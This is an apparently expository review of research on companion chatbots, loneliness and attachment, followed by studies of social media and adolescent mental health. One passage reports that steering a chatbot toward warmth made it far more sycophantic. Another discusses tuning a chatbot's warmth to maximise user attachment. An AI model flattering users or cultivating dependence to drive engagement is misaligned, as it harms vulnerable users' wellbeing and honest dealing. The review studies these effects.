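The best evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness is for the minutes after a chat. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues measured loneliness before and after a session with a companion chatbot (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). It fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and the conversations kept reducing their loneliness. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

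The researchers then varied the chatbot to find out why it worked. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an unhelpful version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful version without empathy had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic version had the largest. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's skill at conversation did. The result held when the researchers asked about loneliness only afterwards, so it was not simply due to the first questionnaire revealing what they were testing. People may still guess what answer the researchers hope for after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot.

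A chatbot built to improve wellbeing may have longer-lasting effects. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students without one. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide.

None of this shows what happens over months of ordinary use, because someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start.

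### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study used a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed things about itself and seemed invested in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

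Developers usually set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can talk it out of those. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the researchers altered those lists at one middle layer:

new list = original list + λ × *v*

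Here *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The researchers trained *v* on about 16,000 pairs of warm and formal replies, adjusting it until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made formal ones more likely. The five versions used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In tests, simulated users asked the chatbot to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Strongly steered versions barely changed, while chatbots with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking.

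The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about personal and emotional matters and the rest to debate UK policy. They gave a random half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and, about a month later, answered further questions.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of claimed feelings and self-disclosure from the effects of the model agreeing with users.

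#### Appeal fell as attachment grew

The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
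| They relied on it or wanted its advice | +2.7 |
| They felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| They saw it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These averages don't show how people's feelings changed. After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

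By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. This is the split between wanting and liking described earlier. Excitement also fades in good friendships, but friends usually come to understand each other better. In the study, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions.

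The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. The study measured separation distress with a single question, asked once a week. Distress rose with every version of the chatbot, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of that distress may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% said they had enjoyed. The weekly rise differed by only about 1.2 points between the warmest and coldest versions.

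Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study where people talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warmer versions than to colder ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

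The trial could not show whether attachment makes people use a chatbot more, because participants were paid to attend every session. The nearest measure was their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month with a warmer chatbot raised this intention, but a single conversation had no effect on it a month later.

#### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set at λ = 0.5, and were lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or gushes over a new user may put people off.

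A company that tuned its chatbot for engagement would have no reason to go to the off-putting extreme. It would probably settle near the moderate level, where people became most attached.

General-purpose models have been moving towards that level. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28, slightly closer to the peak at 0.5 than to unmodified Llama. This matters because people also look for company in general-purpose models. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

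The trend is based on one reply per prompt, rated by a single AI grader whose ratings of warmth may differ from people's. The data end in 2025, so they don't cover models released since. The comparison of developers' models mentioned in the previous section found no substantial trend towards agreement or flattery, so models may have become friendlier without becoming more sycophantic.

#### One extra person for every 23 exposed

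Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their own ratings rose or fell over the month, because averages can't show whether the same people both liked the chatbot less and missed it more.

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treat the last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person will show this pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Given the odds ratio they report, roughly 25% of people with a warmer chatbot would show it, compared with 21% of people with a colder one.

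The statistical support for this is weak. The researchers got a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in risk. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The classification is also crude because it counts any rise or fall, however slight. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point would be placed in the dependency group.

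The figure of one in 23 also partly repeats, in more alarming terms, the trial's finding that warmer chatbots lose their appeal. Separation distress rose for about two thirds of participants, so whether someone was counted in that figure depended mostly on whether their liking declined.

The evidence is stronger for the combination closest to real companionship, which is discussing emotional matters with a warmer chatbot. People in this group had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who debated policy with a colder chatbot (p = 0.002). A case here means a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis of dependence.

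#### No measurable benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warmer chatbots made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD) and no significant difference to social health (0.04 SD). The margins of error are consistent with a benefit of at most about 0.05 SD for emotional health and 0.10 SD for social health. Warmer chatbots lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more in each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

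The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. At the end of the month, people who had discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who had debated policy. The emotional group's health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, and the policy group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

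That suggestion depends on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. This also weakens the claim that a month of chatbot use brings no benefit. The randomised part of the trial compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it would show no difference if both helped, or harmed, people equally.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial can show

A trial by MIT and OpenAI shows the need for a comparison group even more clearly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less with other people. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on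 it and less sociable.

The last finding attracted the most attention, but it doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation while participants chose how long to talk. They averaged only about five minutes a day. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses much of the concern that lonely people talk more, but not the effect of events during the month. If someone's partner left them in the second week, they might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Their data would then link heavy use to growing loneliness, even if the chatbot comforted them.

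The average fall in loneliness is also hard to interpret because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Loneliness might have fallen just as much without one, which would mean the chatbot had no effect, or fallen further, which would mean the chatbot made things worse. People who join a study when they feel low often feel better a month later anyway, and regular contact with researchers may also help.

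The trial can compare one kind of chatbot with another, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. It can't support the claim that chatbots make heavy users lonely or the claim that they reduce loneliness.

### Chatbots against other ways to spend the time

Other trials have compared chatbot use with a different activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who completed the 21-day study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

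The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a 5-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end. The chatbot might have made people want company more, or reminded them of what they lacked. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on the separate questionnaire about social health.

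With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. It is good evidence that ten minutes a day with Replika doesn't greatly improve or harm people's social lives within three weeks, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

Another trial compared a chatbot with a person. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student messaged a supportive chatbot named Sam, messaged a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

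Sam did ease negative mood, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to return a person's empathy, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. This result is a small piece of evidence that mutual care matters to belonging, though Baumeister and Leary had thought it might not be essential. Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student, unlike Sam, might become a friend.

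The result may not apply to people who have nobody to text. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks chatbots could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a pilot programme in New York that gave a chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults and reported a decline in loneliness. The decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, for the same reason as in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

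### The largest trial found harm

The most direct test of everyday personal use comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the study included 12,365 adults in total.

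People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. These last two results are less likely than a loneliness rating to reflect a passing mood. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the plan Fréget and colleagues registered for the trial, already listed real-life interactions as an outcome alongside loneliness.

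This trial is the best evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier on average. The researchers assigned the conversations at random and compared them with ordinary life, while the trials by Kirk and Fang did not do both. However, a trial with more than 12,000 people can detect very small changes, so the effect could be statistically significant and still small.

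It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who choose to talk to a chatbot. Participants had to find something personal to discuss every day, whether or not anything was bothering them. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. If so, part of the harm might come from dwelling on problems every day, and keeping a diary could have a similar effect. A comparison group that kept a diary would have helped test this.

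The French result is compatible with the evidence of short-term relief. A person who feels better after an evening chat may feel less need to call a friend, and a month of such evenings could leave them lonelier. The drop in time with friends and family fits this explanation, although low mood could also have led people to socialise less.

### What happens when people give up AI

Participants in all these trials were asked to use a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of giving up AI assistants, in 625 US adults who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave them up for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

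Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
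| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

A fall of 0.10 SD is small. If loneliness followed a bell curve and the groups started equal, the average person in the two-week group would end up less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. Average time spent socialising over the two weeks did not differ significantly between the groups, although Zhao and colleagues state in their abstract that it rose significantly. The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing.

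Some participants' accounts suggest how ordinary chatbot use could affect loneliness. About 8% of those who described changes in their social lives had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. About 19% described seeking more interaction in general, and 42% noticed little or no change. A chatbot might therefore make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone, even if it doesn't flatter them, claim feelings or try to keep them talking.

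The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, with a difference of 0.16 SD between the groups. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

These results may be biased. Only 74% of the comparison group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, so those who remained may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Participants also knew what they had given up, and the two-week group could earn $80 for complying while the others earned less than $6. Payment and high expectations might lead people to give more positive answers, but then their reported mood should also have improved, and it didn't.

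Loneliness fell no more among people who had spent the most time with AI each day, which is also puzzling if AI makes people lonely in proportion to how much they use it. It did fall more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. They recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to their chatbot.

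### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

No trial has lasted a year, so evidence on longer use comes from surveys of people who use chatbots as they please. In the Gallup survey described at the start, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Gault.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Participants came from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation,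 people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The evidence that loneliness drives people to chatbots and the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier come from different measures, so the two results do not establish a vicious circle. The second result relies on the cruder measure. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

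Heavy users of companion apps may differ from occasional chatbot users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and were more likely to use it for companionship and to confide in it. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link to later wellbeing, but people who were still heavily engaged after a year had lower wellbeing.

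Zhang and colleagues think more intense chatbot use is linked to worse wellbeing mainly because it takes time away from people. At the second survey, chatbot use that was 1 SD more intense went with 0.17 SD less in-person time with others, and each extra 1 SD of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD better wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect link of about −0.02 SD. The researchers measured chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing at the same time, so the order could be reversed. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and then turn to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users also didn't answer the second survey.

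An earlier study from the same laboratory suggests that the risk is concentrated among users with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. These users had lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). They might also have the most to gain from a good companion, so it is unfortunate that the evidence is observational. People with few friends and serious troubles would probably have had low wellbeing even without the app.

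People can value a chatbot highly and remain lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with the closest bonds to a chatbot felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship than those who treated it as a tool, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. This fits Baumeister and Leary's two-part account of the need to belong. A chatbot may make people feel cared for without changing the rest of their social life.

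### The main studies compared

The comparison group largely determines what each result means.

| Study | Design | Compared with | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Randomised experiments | Videos, a person or no activity | One session; one week | Less lonely after chatting |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised trial, 2,028 people | Colder versions of the same chatbot | 4 weeks | More attachment, no difference in emotional or social health |
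| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial, 981 people | Other kinds of chatbot conversation | 4 weeks | Less lonely on average, but heavier users lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial, 183 people | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | Randomised trial, 296 students | A fellow student or a journal | 2 weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
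| Fréget and colleagues | Randomised trial, 12,365 people | Life as usual | 28 days | Lonelier, with less time spent with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | Deactivation experiment, 625 people | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Slightly less lonely without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | Repeated surveys, over 2,000 people | No assigned group | 12 months | Direction depends on the measure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys, 439 people in both | No assigned group | About 12 months | Sustained use linked to lower wellbeing |

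## How social media use affects well-being

Researchers have run much larger trials of social media than of chatbots. Most compare having an account with giving it up, so they measure the combined effect of everything an app offers, including friends' messages, news, adverts and feed ranking. People who give up social media feel slightly better on average. Researchers disagree about how large the benefit is and what it implies for teenagers.

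### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They compared 580 people who deactivated with 1,081 who did not, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for limiting Facebook use. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family, watched more television, and used Facebook much less even after the experiment ended. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

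Two of the same economists then worked with Meta on a trial about 20 times larger, described in Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Some of the researchers were Meta employees, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

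After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had tested.

Some people logged back in, so these figures are adjusted to estimate the effect of staying away completely. On a scale where 0 means using Facebook as often as the control group and 1 means never using it, the $150 offer moved people by 0.87 on average. Dividing a raw difference of about 0.052 SD by 0.87 gives an adjusted estimate of about 0.060 SD.

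If scores followed a bell curve, leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the middle to just above 52% of people. Averaged over both apps and all three feelings, the effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step on the questionnaire, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook.

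People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly replaced it with other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so any benefit probably didn't come from more time offline. It may have come from something specific to Instagram.

The timing may also matter, because the control group's mood worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election and leaving either app avoided more than half of that drop. But the benefit was not significantly larger for people who were more active in politics, which suggests that it didn't come only from missing election news. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all had agreed to leave for $25 a week, so the result may not apply to people most attached to the apps.

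### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to US colleges a few at a time from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. It compared the change at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 20% to 23% at colleges that gain Facebook and from 18% to 19% at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. This method allows for different starting levels, but it assumes that students' mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups of colleges without Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, counts the paper among the few in this field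 whose design may support causal conclusions.

Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to a comparison in Allcott et al. (2025). *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports that depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%. If 20 in every 100 students would have had depression anyway, a 9% increase would bring the number to about 22. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

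Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause was unfavourable comparison with other students. This fits the earlier point that people partly judge the approval they receive against what others get. The result may not apply to Facebook today, which has more than 100 times as many users and a very different design.

### Why meta-analyses disagree

The newest meta-analysis on this subject, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026), pools 35 experiments with 7,160 people. Most of the experiments asked college-aged people to cut down on social media for one to three weeks. On average, depression improved by 0.22 standard deviations (SD), anxiety by 0.19 SD and wellbeing by 0.36 SD. In *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025) pooled ten trials and found that depression symptoms improved by 0.25 SD after adjusting for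 publication bias, the tendency of studies with no effect to go unpublished.

By contrast, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media entirely. According to PsyPost, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. A break could still ease symptoms of depression without making people more satisfied with their lives.

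Researchers disagree partly about how to describe the same numbers. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 people, found an average improvement of 0.17 SD, and called this "only weak support" for restricting use. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites the same trials as evidence of consistent improvement.

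The length of the break from social media may explain some of the conflicting results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088 SD, which was not significantly different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. According to Haidt and Rausch, they found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 SD, while longer ones improved mental health by 0.156 SD.

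People may feel worse at first because they miss the app. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* cites a week-long study in which participants had more cravings and felt more bored, and about 60% lapsed at least once. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* points out that Ferguson also included seven studies that exposed people to social media, mostly for half an hour or less, instead of asking them to cut down. The newest meta-analysis found that longer trials had larger effects on depression, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern between trial length and effect.

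Many participants also fail to cut down by much. In late 2022, researchers at Carleton University in Canada ran three experiments with 644 young adults who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. They told some of them to limit their top three apps to 30 minutes. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants with a limit reduced their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Their mental health didn't improve, and a fourth experiment found no improvement either. This is good evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't help much, but weak evidence about the effects of cutting down substantially.

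People who stick to a limit on social media use may move their socialising elsewhere. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited students to 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The students sent more instant messages and spent as much time on their devices as before. Their wellbeing did not change significantly.

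Participants who cut down can usually guess that the researchers expect them to feel better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier* warns that a control group told to carry on as usual may not solve this problem. Volunteers may also already suspect social media is bad for them, which could raise both their expectations and the real benefit. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem of expectations by having everyone deactivate for at least a week. But expectations can't easily explain everything, because the Carleton participants presumably had them too and felt no better.

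The 2020 election trial, in which more than 31,000 people completed the final survey, is too large to be part of any of these pooled samples. Its effects were about a quarter of the typical pooled estimate for depression and anxiety, so the small trials probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat. However, many of the small trials restricted several apps at once, which may help more than leaving one app and spending the time on others.

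### What is known about adolescents

All of the trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. So Haidt and Rausch rely mainly on results from older people when they conclude that such trials "confirm" a benefit to adolescents. The UK government has piloted restrictions with 13- to 17-year-olds, but it designed the pilots to learn about their experiences, not to establish causal effects. Most of the evidence on younger teenagers comes from surveys.

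In most surveys, heavy users of social media have worse mental health. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used it that much. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies, Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between social media use and depression, and 0.18 for anxiety. When they combined these with broader measures of well-being, the correlation was close to zero.

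A doubled risk and a correlation of 0.13 can describe similar data. Suppose heavy users spend 2.5 standard deviations (SD) more time on social media than light users. With a correlation of 0.13, their depression scores will be 2.5 × 0.13 = 0.33 SD higher on average. If 10% of light users score above the cut-off for depression and scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of heavy users will too. The correlation is low mainly because most of the variation in depression has nothing to do with social media.

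The relationship between social media use and well-being is also nonlinear. In most regions, girls who use social media for less than an hour a day report the highest life satisfaction, and it drops sharply at seven or more hours, according to Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*. The drop is steepest in English-speaking countries. The report also found that, across 47 countries, the difference in life satisfaction between students with a low and high sense of belonging at school was six times the difference between heavy and light users of social media.

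#### Whether depression or social media use comes first

Without an experiment, the best way to study whether social media use or depression comes first is to follow the same teenagers over time. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Jason Nagata and colleagues, who used five annual surveys of 11,279 Americans aged about 12 at the start. They measured problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut back or irritability when unable to log on. In the middle teenage years, a rise in problematic use predicted more depressive symptoms the following year, and a rise in symptoms predicted more problematic use. The pattern was clearest in girls and did not appear for anxiety.

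This suggests that the two can reinforce each other. But something else, such as a falling-out with friends, could cause both, and the study relied on parents to report depression, which they may not notice. Problematic use also differs from ordinary activity. Another study that Dolan cites found no link between how often young people liked or posted and later changes in depression or anxiety.

Young people may be more sensitive to social media at some ages than at others. In 2022, the psychologist Amy Orben and colleagues analysed data from more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. Orben and colleagues suggested that puberty might explain why the link appeared earlier in girls, and that leaving home might explain the link at 19, but they did not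 test either explanation directly.

### The dispute over teenage mental health

Depression and self-harm among US teenagers have increased since about 2012. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think that smartphones and social media are a major cause. Critics, including Orben and the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski, think the evidence is too weak to support this.

#### The case for a large effect

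The best argument on Haidt and Twenge's side is that experiments on individuals miss much of the harm. Felton (2026) sets this out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. In a typical trial, researchers ask someone who has used social media for years to stop for a few weeks while their friends carry on. Haidt and Twenge are concerned with what happens when almost an entire generation joins social media and stays for years.

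Those effects could be very different. In Felton's example, a girl who joins young gets into the habit of comparing herself with others, and three weeks away do little to change it. A teenager who quits can still be affected by friends who have become more depressed, or miss plans that others make online. The student in the earlier Instagram and TikTok example was worse off leaving alone but better off if everyone left. A trial of individuals would measure only the first effect.

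Studies of whole areas can capture these wider effects. Haidt and Rausch cite research in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US that links the arrival of high-speed internet to worse mental health, especially among young people and women. The one exception they found, a study of the US from 2000 to 2008, links high-speed internet to better mental health and attributes the improvement to a better local economy. High-speed internet also brought games, streaming and pornography, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

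The college study is more specific, and it also covers effects that spread between students, because Facebook reached whole campuses. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is about 40% larger than the effect of individuals leaving Facebook in 2020. The two studies involved different people and very different versions of Facebook, but comparing them doesn't suggest that the wider effects are many times larger than the effects on individuals.

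#### The case for doubt

Critics argue that the correlations are small and may have little to do with cause. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies she cited don't show that the influence runs only from mental health to social media use, and Nagata's results support them on this. Ferguson (2026) goes further than Odgers in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, arguing that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health after accounting for personality, family and school.

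The 2020 election trial gives critics a stronger reason for doubt. Allcott and colleagues used their data to calculate what ordinary surveys would have found, both by comparing different people and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. If the same is true for teenagers, even thousands of surveys could be misleading.

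The international pattern also poses a problem for Haidt and Twenge's argument. Young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe over the past 15 years. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report that elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common. But Haidt and Rausch note that 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Felton notes, however, that US teenage suicides began to rise around 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones.

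Each side can also find plenty of research to cite. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports reached different conclusions, and less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

#### How much proof is enough

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide whether harm is more likely than not, as in a civil trial. They argue that little is lost if teenagers wait until 16 for an account and social media turns out to be safe, whereas letting them join earlier could harm millions if it turns out to be harmful. But they also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of US teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported, and 74% said it makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives.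 Those benefits relate directly to the need to belong, and isolated teenagers might lose the most by waiting.

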